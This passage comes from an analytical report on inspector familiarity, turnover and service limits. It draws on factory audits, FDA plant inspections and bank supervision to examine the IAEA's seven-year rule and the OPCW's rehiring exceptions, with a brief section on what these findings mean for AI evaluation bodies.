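Short and colleagues found that audit teams reported 4% fewer violations, an average of 6.2 instead of 6.5, when they included somebody who had audited the factory before. They measured this separately from the general decline in violations as factories fix the faults that auditors point out. A second audit found nearly one violation fewer than the first, whoever carried it out. The 4% may still include some real improvement, if managers fix the things they know a particular auditor will check.

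If the whole drop came from missed violations, it would be equivalent to an inspector recognising 4% fewer defects. In the earlier example of a store with ten defective items out of 100, that would lower the chance of detection by only about one percentage point. Who paid for the audit had twice as large an effect as familiarity, with auditors finding 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the buyer did.

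The results also show that moving inspectors between sites has a different effect from replacing them. Sending an auditor with five years' service who has never seen the factory avoids the 4% loss. Sending a newcomer with one year's service also avoids it, but loses about 17% through inexperience. A body that wants inspectors who are new to a site therefore loses less by exchanging sites among its veterans than by ending their employment through service limits.

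Familiarity looks more harmful in the device plants. Ball and colleagues found that the risk of a recall was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant than after the first, and 57% higher after the third. Inspection results also became less informative. After a first visit, a "no action" result predicted fewer recalls than an official-action result. Each further visit by the same investigator removed about half of this difference.

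Returning investigators were no less likely to give the most serious grade, official action. An agency that checked only for leniency in those decisions might therefore see nothing wrong while recalls rose. Co-author Enno Siemsen suggested in Today's Medical Developments that a plant may relax its standards once its managers know the investigator. If so, some of the harm comes from changes at the plant rather than from anything the investigator overlooks.

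A result in the study's online appendix complicates the case against familiarity. Of the 1,570 repeat visits, 1,147 were back-to-back, because the same investigator had also done the previous inspection. In the other 423, someone else had inspected the plant in between. Ball and colleagues found that each back-to-back visit was associated with a recall risk about 22% higher, and each of the others with a risk about 40% lower. Knowing a site may therefore be useful if another investigator inspects it between visits. The returning investigator can notice what has changed, and the plant has had to satisfy someone else in the meantime.

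That interpretation rests on a small group of visits, and there were only 171 third visits of any kind. Investigators were also not matched to plants entirely at random. Recent recalls and earlier inspection results did not predict whether an investigator with experience of the site would come, but plants making devices that needed the FDA's most demanding form of approval did get investigators who knew them better. The researchers controlled for this type of product, but could not control for every way such plants differ. Their estimate that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, a fall of 20%, assumes that familiarity causes the whole difference.

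Research on banks gives another reason to preserve local knowledge. *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (2017) found that banks borrowed more relative to their capital after regulators closed field offices, especially where the closure lengthened the drive between the bank and its supervisor. The paper's explanation is that nearby supervisors pick up information that does not appear in financial statements. This finding does not contradict the one about back-to-back inspections, because a nearby office can keep such knowledge while changing the person who visits.

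### What happened when experienced supervisors left

None of these studies of inspection records measures detection before and after a body lost its experienced staff. The closest case is the 1983 relocation of a US bank supervisor, which Kandrac and Schlusche (2017) studied in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*. The Federal Home Loan Bank of Little Rock oversaw specialist mortgage lenders called savings and loan associations in five southern states. It moved to Dallas within a few months of getting approval, and 37 of the 48 employees in its supervision division resigned rather than move.

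Nine of the eleven who moved were clerical or administrative staff, which left two field supervisors for nearly 500 institutions. Before the move, the bank's president warned that keeping staff was especially important because the "unique skills required" were not readily available in any job market.

Examiners checked the lenders' books for technical compliance and had no authority to judge what a loan was worth. Supervisors assessed the quality of loans and managers and could ask for changes. Most of the supervisors, whose work required more judgement, left, while examiners left in smaller numbers. The disruption also reduced the number of examinations, which did not recover until 1986. In the 1984 fiscal year, the share of examiners who were trainees was about twice the national share.

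Lenders in the district responded by taking more risk. Their holdings of risky property investments rose by 3.5 to 5 percentage points of assets compared with similar lenders elsewhere, and the gap exceeded seven points by the end of 1985. Commercial banks in the same area, which had a different supervisor, showed no such increase, so a local property boom is an unlikely explanation. Kandrac and Schlusche added in the peer-reviewed version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), that the lenders also grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital.

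At the start of 1986, other districts agreed to lend 250 staff for a six-week round of examinations. Enforcement actions rose 76% from the previous calendar year and the additional risk-taking stopped, but much of the damage had already been done. Resolving the district's failed lenders cost the deposit insurance fund a share of their assets 30 to 48 percentage points higher than for failed lenders elsewhere. The district's failed lenders were also about three times as likely to have been below the minimum capital requirement a year before they failed, which suggests that supervisors were slow to close them.

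The jump in enforcement is the closest thing in this literature to a count of what a depleted staff had missed. But it doesn't isolate the effect of experience, because the district lost most of its supervisors as well as their skills. If the same number of newcomers had replaced them immediately, much of the damage might have been prevented. Kandrac and Schlusche also measured mainly what the lenders did, not the share of problems that supervisors found.

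The model took the number of violations as fixed. In the Dallas district, however, weaker oversight was followed by riskier behaviour, so a loss of staff can increase both the number of problems and the share that goes unnoticed. For a verification body, any increase in violations would depend on whether the inspected party knows that the staff have left.

### What carries over to arms control and AI testing

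The IAEA can't repeat these studies on its own records, because it has too few confirmed diversions to compare one group of inspectors with another. It could count smaller discrepancies, such as errors in a plant's books, but inspectors who are good at finding those may not be equally good at finding a hidden programme. Inspecting a state that is deliberately hiding something also differs from inspecting a careless factory. The state can study a returning inspector's habits, while the inspector can remember how the plant looked before. None of these studies shows which of the two would gain more from repeat visits.

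The results on mixed teams are more relevant to nuclear inspections, where two people often work together. Short and colleagues counted a team as familiar if even one member had been there before, and they got similar results when they looked only at teams of two or more. Adding a new colleague apparently does not cancel the effect of familiarity, at least in factory audits, so pairing someone who knows the plant with someone who does not may not offer the benefits of both.

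The finding most likely to apply to AI evaluators is that recent practice matters more than old practice, since models change even faster than drug plants do. Familiarity would come from testing one developer's models repeatedly, with the same contacts at the company and the same ideas about how its safeguards fail. The 8% effect of who pays is also relevant. AISI and CAISI are not funded by developers' fees, but their reliance on voluntary access might make an evaluator reluctant to press a disputed finding.

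AI evaluation bodies have one advantage over the researchers who study factories. They could give their staff a model with a weakness that a colleague had planted, and record who finds it and how long it takes. Because the organisers would know what was there, they could measure detection probability directly and compare newcomers with veterans. They could also repeat the exercise after an experienced evaluator left. However, a planted weakness may be easier to find than one nobody has thought of.

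## Service limits for nuclear safeguards inspectors

For decades, the IAEA in practice exempted inspectors from its usual seven-year service limit because training them was slow and expensive. It now applies the limit to inspectors too, and two former senior Agency officials have argued for changing it.

### How the contracts work

New IAEA staff members usually start on a fixed-term contract of two or three years, according to *IAEA Safeguards*, a study for the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues, 2019). The Agency can then extend the contract by one or two years at a time, depending on performance, until the total reaches seven years and the person has to leave. People often call this "the seven-year rule", although it is not a formal rule.

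The Agency's own term is "rotation policy", which is confusing. Elsewhere, rotation usually means moving to another post with the same employer.

The IAEA's vacancy notice *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025) gives the current terms. It offered a 36-month contract subject to the rotation policy and required at least five years of relevant experience. The Agency posted it in April 2025 for a training course running from March to August 2026, so it takes about 16 months to get from an advertisement to a trained inspector. To have a successor ready when an inspector reaches the limit, managers would have to advertise during the first year of that inspector's last two-year contract.

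The training course takes up a sixth of an inspector's first contract. An inspector who leaves when that contract ends works for 30 months after training, compared with 78 months for one who stays seven years.

### How inspectors lost their exemption

The limit originally applied to scientific staff. According to Rockwood and colleagues, the Agency exempted inspectors because it valued their long institutional memory and had spent heavily on recruiting and training them. The Agency extended the limit to inspectors only in the decade or so before the 2019 study.

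The IAEA seems to have adopted a firm limit partly because of legal disputes. Its staff can take employment complaints to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears cases against dozens of international bodies, including the OPCW. The Agency's contracts state that the holder should not expect an extension, but the tribunal found in several cases that an employer's repeated extensions had created that expectation anyway, after about seven years. Trevor Findlay, who studies the IAEA as an organisation, argued in a 2012 report, *Unleashing the Nuclear Watchdog*, that Director General Mohamed ElBaradei formally introduced the limit because of such appeals in the 1990s. Rockwood and colleagues repeat his account, which is hard to reconcile with their own statement that there is no formal rule. Perhaps ElBaradei adopted a policy that allowed exceptions.

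In January 1994 the tribunal ruled on Jiang v. IAEA, a case about the Agency's decision not to extend a fixed-term contract. According to a United Nations summary, the tribunal can review such a decision even though it is at the employer's discretion, and the employer has a duty to protect a staff member's independence. An organisation therefore could not assume that a contract's end date would rule out a legal challenge.

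A service limit that applies to every inspector is easier to defend than a decision about one person, because managers do not have to explain why they kept one inspector and let another go. The International Labour Organization Administrative Tribunal dismissed a complaint about the IAEA's "tenure policy" in Judgment 2702, which Fauth (2011) lists in *Semi-Annual Review International Labour Organization Administrative Tribunal 104th Session*. Tribunals also dismiss complaints on procedural grounds, so the dismissal alone does not establish that the judges approved of the policy.

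If Findlay's account is right, the seven-year figure came from case law about job expectations, not from any finding about when inspectors become less useful. A different kind of contract might solve the legal problem without removing inspectors.

### How many people the limit affects

The IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) reports 1,136 regular professional staff across all departments in June 2025. Of these, 83 were on a final fixed-term contract, and the Agency expected another 277 to reach retirement age within seven years.

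These figures leave the share of staff on long-term contracts unclear, but they allow a rough estimate. If everyone under the limit stays for exactly seven years and spends the last one or two on a final contract, between one seventh and two sevenths of them are on a final contract at any time. The 83 final contracts would then imply that the limit covers about 290 to 580 people, or a quarter to a half of the professional staff. The true number is higher if many people leave before they get a final contract.

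The rate of departures also suggests that many people stay longer than seven years. In the two years to June 2025, 249 professional staff left, or about 11% a year. If nobody could stay beyond seven years, at least 14% would have to leave each year unless the workforce was growing, but it was shrinking.

The gap is larger for inspectors. Keeping 275 field inspectors under a strict seven-year limit would require about 39 recruits a year. But the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reported that 11 new inspectors completed the introductory course in the year to June 2025, and that another 11 started it in March. Even 22 recruits a year would leave the IAEA about 17 short.

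There are three possible explanations. The Agency may make many exceptions, as it presumably did for the inspector with 16 years' service whom Henriques interviewed. Inspectors who joined before the limit applied to them may still hold long contracts. The Agency may also be letting the number of inspectors fall. If the second explanation is right, much of the limit's effect will come only as those inspectors retire. Of the 78 professional staff due to reach retirement age between 2025 and 2027, 30 work in the safeguards department.

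### Vacancies and the budget

A shortage of money may now be reducing the Agency's staff more than the service limit is. In June 2025, 199 of its 1,335 regular professional posts (15%) were vacant, up from 11% two years earlier. The IAEA said the rate rose because budget constraints had delayed recruitment. It had made 175 appointments in two years. At that pace, filling the existing vacancies would take more than two years even if nobody else left. The figures do not separate safeguards from other departments.

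The frozen 2026 budget is unlikely to help. Wealthy member states cannot cover a shortfall in inspection funding with extra contributions, because the Agency's Statute requires it to pay for inspections from the regular budget. Rockwood and colleagues explain that this rule is meant to keep inspections neutral. They also quote an earlier warning by the Director General that further cuts would force the Agency to reduce the number of inspectors.

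A service limit and a hiring freeze make each other worse. Managers know in advance when an inspector will leave, but this is of little use if they have no money to recruit a successor 16 months ahead. An expiring contract also lets an organisation save a salary without dismissing anyone. When money is short, managers are tempted to leave the post empty, even if the departing inspector was the only person who knew a particular plant well.

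### The case against the limit

Pierre Goldschmidt, who had previously run the safeguards department, warned of "an incipient crisis in staffing" in *Identifying the Right Skills and Expertise* (2010). He was especially worried about technical specialities in which the Agency competes with private companies, and he blamed its salaries as well as its contracts. A candidate for these posts has to give up an established career, and often move a family to Vienna, for a job that is guaranteed for three years and will probably end after seven.

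The limit also increases the share of an inspector's service spent in training. Six months of training takes up 7% of a seven-year stay, but less than 4% of a fourteen-year stay. That difference is fairly small, and it excludes the time colleagues spend supervising each new recruit.

A service limit lowers average proficiency more in jobs that take longer to learn. In the earlier model, with a learning time constant of two years and newcomers who start at 0.7 of full proficiency (the value that fits the factory audits), average proficiency is 0.92 under a seven-year limit and 0.96 under a fourteen-year one. Most managers would accept a loss of that size if the limit brought other benefits. For a job with a time constant of four years and a starting proficiency of 0.5, the averages are 0.76 and 0.86. These inputs are guesses, but the comparison suggests that a single limit for every post reduces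 proficiency most in the specialities that are hardest to learn.

Rockwood and colleagues name two such specialities. Environmental-sample analysts interpret the traces of nuclear material that inspectors collect on swabs. Material-balance analysts compare what a plant has received and shipped with what is still there, and judge whether a discrepancy is ordinary measurement error. Both need years to become fully useful. A material-balance analyst who has followed a plant for ten years knows which discrepancies recur, while a successor has only the numbers and any notes.

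Replacements may also be getting harder to find. Rockwood and colleagues describe a shrinking pool of people who have themselves worked with nuclear facilities. Across the whole Agency, each professional vacancy attracted an average of 142 applications in the two years to June 2025. This suggests no overall shortage of applicants, but it does not show how many could do an inspector's job.

The work has also come to rely more on judgement. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, explain that the Agency used to follow criteria that prescribed the same frequency and intensity of checks for every plant of a given type. It now plans its checks around each state as a whole, and more than 100 groups of staff evaluate individual states. Carlson and colleagues acknowledge that the old criteria were inflexible and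 sometimes led to too many inspections. But the criteria were easier for a newcomer to apply because they specified which checks to make.

Rockwood and colleagues worry that a service limit could make inspectors less independent. An inspector who must leave after seven years needs another job, and many of the suitable ones are with governments or nuclear companies. Somebody who expects to return to a national nuclear authority may hesitate to annoy it. There seems to be no evidence on how often this happens, but the risk weakens the claim that a limit makes inspectors more impartial by keeping them at a distance from the states they inspect.

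### The case for the limit

The most practical argument for service limits is that they remove staff who have stopped trying, without requiring managers to document poor performance. Rockwood and colleagues call the problem "retiring in place". A person who does the minimum for twenty years costs the Agency a salary and may also block a senior post that a better colleague could fill. Managers could instead extend only the contracts of people who perform well, but they would have to document both good and bad performance, which by most accounts the Agency does not usually do.

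This is a real benefit, but if one inspector in ten performs badly, a strict limit forces out nine good inspectors for each bad one. The bad one can also stay for up to seven years if managers grant every extension. The Agency can act earlier, when the first contract ends and at each renewal after that. Managers who are unwilling to do so probably would not make good use of a longer contract either.

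Another argument for the limit is that new recruits bring recent scientific knowledge, which presumably mattered most for the scientific staff to whom the limit first applied. Safeguards technology changes too. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA authorised a robotic viewing device for detecting missing material in spent fuel and extended a software package for reviewing inspection data to more than 20 additional facilities. But existing staff can learn to use new equipment, and the department ran 47 different training courses that year. Replacing people is more useful when the Agency lacks a whole discipline it needs, such as expertise in a new type of reactor.

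Member states have a political interest in open posts because they want their own citizens on the staff. In June 2025, 72 of the 180 members had nobody in a regular professional post. In 2023 the General Conference, where all members have a vote, asked the Director General to use retirements and the rotation policy to recruit from countries with few or no staff. Departures have also helped the Agency reach equal numbers of men and women, since women received 148 of the 175 appointments in the two years after that request.

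A wider range of nationalities among inspectors could help verification by adding languages and experience of more kinds of plant, and it may make states more willing to trust the results. But any state that gains from open posts has a reason to support the limit whether or not it improves inspections, which may explain why the policy has survived criticism from safeguards specialists.

Another argument for service limits, though a weak one, is that long-serving inspectors may become too familiar with the plants they inspect. The Agency can address this by sending veterans to different countries, and a service limit still allows an inspector to visit one plant for seven years.

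### Proposed alternatives

Goldschmidt wanted the Agency to let new staff choose between the existing type of contract and, after a year's probation, an open-ended one like those in the private sector. The Agency could end an open-ended contract at any time, with proper notice and compensation that rose with length of service. He argued that this would let the Agency keep specialists who performed well and dismiss those who did not. He expected almost universal resistance to change, and thought the proposal would need the full support of the Director General and the member states.

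His proposal would remove the fixed end date, but the Agency would have to manage performance much better. Managers who will not document poor work now could end up with weak inspectors on open-ended contracts. A dismissed inspector could also appeal to the ILO tribunal, where the Agency would need the records that its managers have been reluctant to write. Because the Agency could dismiss inspectors at any time, a state that dislikes an inspector's questions might press it to do so, and compensating the inspector would not protect the inspection.

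Rockwood and colleagues suggested smaller changes, such as moving people to other posts within the Agency when their time in one is up. The Agency would keep their skills, and the post would still become vacant. It already makes some moves like this, with 52 "career development reassignments" among professional staff in the two years to June 2025. An inspector could become an analyst in the same department, for example, and a former inspector probably knows better than an outsider how far to rely on an inspection report.

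Another suggestion is to grant or require sabbaticals for safeguards staff. A year at a reactor or a national laboratory would refresh an inspector's technical knowledge, which answers much of the argument that long-serving inspectors fall behind on recent science. But the Agency would lose a year of the inspector's work, and some inspectors would not come back.

Rockwood and colleagues also proposed longer contracts for posts where competence takes years to develop. They wanted staff to be able to see the criteria for extensions. Without clear criteria, managers could use an exception for "essential" specialists to reward people they like. A reasonable version might allow seven years for posts that a recruit can learn quickly and fourteen for material-balance analysts, followed by an open competition for the post.

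### Special missions and inspectors whom states refuse

The Agency's own priorities can also concentrate experience in a few teams. Iran has taken up a great deal of safeguards staff time, especially after the 2015 nuclear deal, and the department has a separate Office for Verification in Iran. It has also kept a team ready for North Korea. Such teams tend to attract the most capable people, who then have less time for the other states, of which there are about 180. Members of a dedicated team also stop moving between country teams, so colleagues elsewhere learn less from them.

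The service limit makes it harder to use inspectors elsewhere after a long assignment to one country. An inspector who spends two years learning the job and four on Iran has only one year left for other countries. Without a limit, the Agency could return that person to ordinary inspections for another decade.

North Korea is an extreme case. It expelled the Agency's inspectors in April 2009, more than two seven-year terms ago. If the seven-year limit were applied strictly, nobody now in the inspectorate would have inspected a North Korean facility as an IAEA employee. If the country let inspectors in again, the Agency would have to rely on old records, satellite images, exceptions to the limit and the memories of former staff.

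Something similar may be starting in Iran, where inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. All inspections in Iran stopped after the attacks of June 2025, Grossi said in September (IAEA, 2025). Some later resumed, but by November the Agency had gone five months without access to Iran's enriched uranium, according to another statement (IAEA, 2025). An inspector who joined in 2019 reaches the usual service limit in 2026. The longer the bombed sites stay closed, the fewer serving inspectors will know what they looked like before the attacks, and departing inspectors cannot take their successors there to show them.

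States can also exclude experienced inspectors, because the Agency needs a state's acceptance before designating an inspector to work there. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors, including experts in uranium enrichment. Grossi said this removed about a third of the core group of the Agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran. None of them had resigned or reached a service limit, so the loss would not have appeared in any turnover rate.

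The withdrawn inspectors could still analyse data in Vienna and advise colleagues who were going to Iran, but they could no longer notice something on site and ask about it at once. Losing inspectors this way can do more damage per person than a service limit does, because a state can choose to exclude those most likely to find something.

Other states besides Iran also refuse or delay inspectors. According to Rockwood and colleagues, in 2017 about a quarter of the states with safeguards agreements had a limited number of designated inspectors or none, and inspectors had trouble getting visas in a tenth of them. They thought some of these states might not understand their obligations, and also mentioned a few cases of inspectors behaving badly. Experienced inspectors cannot use their experience in a country that refuses them entry, whatever its reason.

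### Has turnover led to a missed violation?

Critics of the service limit base their case on training costs, scarce skills and plausible assumptions about institutional memory. None of them has named a violation that the IAEA missed because an experienced inspector had left.

The Agency's best-known failure, in Iraq, is evidence for both sides. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside its declared activities. Findlay (2021), in *Transforming IAEA Safeguards Culture*, attributes the Agency's earlier failure to detect the programme largely to a shared belief that safeguards covered only declared material. The negotiators of the 1970 safeguards system had decided that the Agency would not search for secret plants. As memories of the negotiations faded, new staff assumed that the Agency's task was limited to declared material,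 though the agreements gave it wider responsibilities.

The IAEA's poor early records seem to be an argument for keeping experienced staff. Inspectors' reports were unsystematic and badly filed, so newcomers could not easily recover the history from the archive. In 1993 Rich Hooper, a senior safeguards official, tried to find out why the IAEA had concentrated on declared material. He spent about two weeks with David Fischer, who had long experience of the agency, and concluded that no answer could be found.

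But this happened while inspectors were exempt from the limit. Long-serving staff shared the belief and passed it on, and some of those who questioned it were new. Laura Rockwood, lead author of the 2019 study, was surprised to find it even among the Agency's lawyers when she joined in 1985. Findlay also tells of Roger Howsley, who worked for British Nuclear Fuels and asked his boss why anyone would divert material they had declared. His boss told him he would understand eventually.

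Turnover was at most a small part of the explanation. Findlay also points to tight budgets, governments that did not want intrusive inspections, and a ban on using intelligence or press reports in safeguards decisions. Longer contracts would not have changed any of this, or the fact that engineers were more comfortable measuring known material than speculating about what might be hidden.

If turnover caused inspectors to miss a violation, outsiders might never find out. Carlson and colleagues note that information from states was very important in most, and perhaps all, cases where the Agency found that a country had broken its obligations. When an intelligence service provides the first clue, it is hard to tell whether a more experienced inspector would have found one earlier. They also complained that the Agency publishes too little for outsiders to judge the quality of its safeguards work.

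Better records could show whether inspections run late, or analysts take longer to resolve discrepancies, after an experienced person reaches the seven-year limit, though they would not uncover a violation that nobody has noticed. Rockwood and colleagues wanted the Agency's annual Safeguards Implementation Report to identify problems caused by its own staffing, equipment or administration, as well as those caused by states. They also favoured publishing the report without restrictions. Findlay called for a survey by outside management experts that would include the effects of the rotation policy on safeguards staff.

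## Service limits and rehiring of chemical weapons inspectors

Inspectors at the OPCW usually have to leave after seven years. The member states wrote this limit into the organisation's staff regulations, so the Director-General needs their permission to keep anyone longer. Since 2011 they have agreed to four kinds of exception, two for people who stay past the limit and two for people who leave and come back.

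### A "non-career organisation"

The Conference of the States Parties is the annual meeting of the OPCW's member states. In July 1999, two years after the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force, it adopted Staff Regulation 4.4, according to the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2019). The regulation limits total service to seven years unless the member states specify otherwise. They call the OPCW a "non-career organisation", meaning that staff should not expect to spend their whole careers there.

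The states have repeated that phrase in every later decision on rehiring without giving a reason for it. One likely reason is that the founders expected the main job to end, and so had little reason to promise careers. Writing as Director-General in *In the Post Destruction Era, a Continuous Need for the OPCW*, Arias (2024) said they had seen the organisation's primary mission as overseeing the elimination of Cold War stockpiles. That task took 26 years, nearly four full terms of service.

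The OPCW tells applicants about the limit. In one vacancy notice, it offered a three-year contract with six months' probation and warned that professional staff could serve no more than seven years in total. Staff pay into a provident fund, and the OPCW contributes twice as much as they do so that they have some capital when they leave.

The limit covers nearly all professional staff, including chemists who know how to take samples of nerve agent. The ambassadors from New Zealand and Panama led talks on changing the policy in 2023, and their *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (Gordon and Ward Neiman, 2023) lists the exceptions. General Service staff, who do clerical and support work, can stay indefinitely, as can professional staff in language services, such as translators.

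### Staying longer for destruction work

A 2003 decision had given the Director-General some power to extend contracts past seven years. In November 2011 the OPCW (2011) limited this power to extensions needed to verify the destruction of chemical weapons and capped total service at ten years. The states called the 2011 decision a one-time measure that would set no precedent.

The power to grant these extensions ended on 29 April 2016, when everyone subject to the limit who had served more than seven years had to leave, including people who had not yet reached ten years. Countries continued destroying declared stockpiles until July 2023, so the OPCW could not use these extensions for the last seven years of that work.

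The states had agreed in 2011 that the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, could later look for other ways to secure the necessary skills. In December 2014, about 17 months before the extensions ended, the Conference allowed the Director-General to rehire former inspectors.

### Rehiring former inspectors

The Conference renewed the permission in 2017, 2019, 2022 and 2024, and the terms hardly changed between the last three renewals. The Director-General may rehire a former inspector only if no other qualified candidate with relevant experience, including anyone who could be promoted, is available. An inspector can be rehired only once, for up to three years, and must first have had a break in service, for which the states set no minimum length.

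Age also rules out some former inspectors, because nobody may pass the retirement age during their first contract after returning. The OPCW's vacancy notice *Inspector (P-4) Rehire* was for a two-year contract. With a retirement age of 65, a former inspector would have to start such a contract by age 63.

The reasons for renewal became more urgent. In 2019 the states mainly wanted to preserve expertise in chemical weapons and build a better system for managing knowledge. By the time of the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2022), the pandemic had reduced inspections for three years, and new inspectors had not gained enough experience for promotion. The Secretariat (the OPCW's staff) expected a shortage in 2023 and 2024, when 21 inspection team leaders would reach their service limit.

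According to the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024), 35 inspectors reached the end of their regular service in 2023, exactly as forecast, and 21 of them were team leaders. The OPCW still didn't have enough people ready to replace them. The seven-year service limit counts calendar years, so an inspector who joined in early 2020 used up almost three of those years while there were few inspections to take part in.

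The 35 would have joined in about 2016, probably to replace staff on extended contracts who had to leave that year. If the OPCW filled many posts at once that spring, the new inspectors would all reach their own limit seven years later. Their successors would then leave together in about 2030, unless some resign early or the OPCW staggers their contracts.

The states also capped the number of returning inspectors, and in 2024 they relaxed the cap slightly. Until then, rehired people could make up no more than 20% of the inspectors in the Secretariat. Now they can fill up to 20% of the authorised posts, counting vacant ones, so the change helps most when the OPCW is short of staff. For example, if 20 of 100 authorised posts were vacant, the old rule would have allowed 16 rehired inspectors, while the new one allows 20.

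The cap is high compared with the number of people likely to return. If each rehired inspector stays for three years and everyone else for seven, more than half of those who reach the limit would have to come back to keep a fifth of the posts filled with rehired inspectors. If a quarter came back, they would fill about a tenth of the posts.

### Exceptions for other staff

Rehiring inspectors did not help the analysts, planners and trainers elsewhere in the Secretariat. In 2018 independent experts assessed the effects of the service limit, and the Director-General urged member states to consider adapting the policy in line with the experts' recommendations (OPCW, 2018). Talks between 2020 and 2022 covered two modest changes: granting a small number of extensions and rehiring former staff after a long break. Neither became policy at the time.

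SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, listed tenure among the subjects on which delegates reached or nearly reached consensus at the five-yearly review of the convention in May 2023. An observer for CBW Events, which reports on meetings about chemical and biological weapons, gave the tenure limit as an example of a past decision that states could reconsider to make the organisation more effective.

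Gordon and Ward Neiman then held five meetings between September and November. Most delegations supported modest changes, and several cited the IAEA and the body that prepares for the nuclear test ban as comparable organisations. The states agreed on extensions but not on rehiring.

At the end of November, the OPCW (2023) allowed the Director-General to grant one-year extensions, up to three per person, for no more than ten posts at a time. The work must require continuity, and the staff member must have an excellent record in conduct, performance and knowledge sharing.

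New Zealand and Mexico brought the rehiring proposal back a year later. The Conference passed it to the Executive Council, and in March 2025 the OPCW (2025) agreed that former staff could return for a second term of seven years, in at most 20 posts at a time. The Director-General chooses which posts to open to them, and they compete with other applicants. They should normally have been away for at least three years, but the Director-General can waive this when the work requires it.

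| First agreed | Who can stay or return | Extra service | Limit on numbers | End or review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Staff needed to verify destruction | Up to ten years in total | None in the decision | Ended April 2016 |
| 2014 | Former inspectors, as a last resort | Up to three years | 20% of authorised inspector posts since 2024 | Review in 2026 |
| 2023 | Staff whose work needs continuity | Up to three years, one at a time | 10 posts | Review after three years |
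| 2025 | Former staff, in open competition | Seven years | 20 posts | Review in 2027 |

The 2025 exception changes the policy most, because it allows a specialist to work for 14 years in total. It also applies to inspectors, who can now compete for a second full term instead of waiting for the OPCW to run out of other candidates. But skills may fade during a three-year absence, as they seemed to among the American drug-plant investigators, so returning specialists would probably need retraining. Good specialists may also have settled into other jobs by then.

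The annual extensions agreed in 2023 could also make inspectors less independent. An inspector hoping for three extensions has a reason each year to avoid trouble with managers or a powerful member state. The requirement for an excellent record protects against favouritism only if the evaluations are honest.

### The experience the OPCW now needs

For most of the OPCW's history, its inspectors could learn about chemical weapons by watching countries destroy them, but few such opportunities remain. By July 2030, any inspector on a regular seven-year term who monitored the declared stockpiles will have reached the service limit. New inspectors will mostly visit civilian chemical plants, where they are unlikely to see a munition or a live nerve agent.

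The OPCW has had to investigate attacks and threats. Its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) lists missions over the past decade in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The Secretariat has set up an Office of Special Missions to run this work, with a small core staff who need the highest level of skill.

Investigators have to collect samples in places that may still be poisonous and record who handles each one, so that a government cannot plausibly claim that somebody tampered with it. They may also have to interview witnesses and run a mobile laboratory. An inspector who has spent seven years checking chemical companies' production records would have practised few of these skills.

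The OPCW teaches some of the skills inspectors need in courses. In the year to mid-2025, 11 new inspectors completed their initial training, and 13 inspectors took an advanced course in Slovakia where they practised investigations with live agents. Two other courses in handling toxic chemicals had 25 places in total. These numbers are small compared with the 35 inspectors who reached the service limit in 2023, although the OPCW presumably trained others in between. An inspector also gets only a few days with real agents on a course, but might have spent weeks at a destruction plant.

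Inspectors still do some work with actual weapons. In August 2026, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs in Syria, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Demand for investigations may also grow. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, delivered in November 2026, the United Kingdom accused Russia of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine, asked for the OPCW to independently identify those responsible, and raised allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan.

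No state has requested a challenge inspection or an investigation of alleged use, the convention's two formal procedures for suspected violations, since the convention took effect in 1997. States have asked for less formal missions instead. Staff therefore learn to run the formal procedures through exercises, and those who took part in them leave after seven years, like other staff.

### Whether rehiring has worked

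In July 2025 the Secretariat told the Executive Council that rehiring had had a "noticeable positive impact" on the OPCW's effectiveness, mainly because rehired inspectors shared what they knew. It gave no figures, and it had an interest in reporting a benefit because it wanted to keep and possibly expand its power to rehire. The member states' decisions from 2019 to 2024 also do not include the number of inspectors who had returned.

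The states ask the Director-General to report on the effects of rehiring, and they relied on those reports when they renewed the practice. But the findings they cited from the 2022 and 2024 reports concern the shortage of experience among junior inspectors. The OPCW drew a similar point from the 2024 report, that the seven-year limit makes it hard to keep a balance of technical specialities. These findings support the case that the OPCW needed experienced people, but neither they nor the 35 departures in 2023 show whether the people it rehired met that need.

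The earlier model, with the values that fit the factory audits, gives a rough estimate of how much rehiring could help. In an illustrative body of 100 inspectors, average proficiency rises only from 0.92 to 0.93 if rehired veterans who have forgotten nothing always hold 20 of the posts.

Rehiring helps more when many people leave together. If 35 of the 100 reach the limit at once, average proficiency falls by about 0.10 if newcomers replace them all, but by about 0.04 if 20 of the 35 soon return. When those 20 leave for good three years later, the 15 newcomers have reached a proficiency of 0.93 and can help train the next group. Later departures are also spread out, because the two groups of newcomers finish their terms in different years. On these assumptions, rehiring is most useful as a temporary measure, which is how the member states describe it, although they have renewed it four times.

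Average proficiency does not account for teaching, which the Secretariat considers the main benefit of rehiring. An OPCW job description for a rehired inspector included finding gaps in the experience of assigned inspectors, planning how to fill them and preparing junior inspectors for promotion. Helping several future team leaders become ready a year sooner could easily be worth more than a veteran's own inspections. But veterans who spend time on staff appraisals and training have less time for fieldwork.

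The OPCW could check some of this with records it probably has. It already evaluates inspectors in exercises with live agents, so it could compare the results of teams trained by a rehired inspector with the results of teams that were not. It could also publish how long junior inspectors take to qualify as team leaders. Managers may assign the best juniors to the best mentors, which could bias both measures, but both would be better evidence than a general statement that the effect was positive.

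### Why states keep the limit

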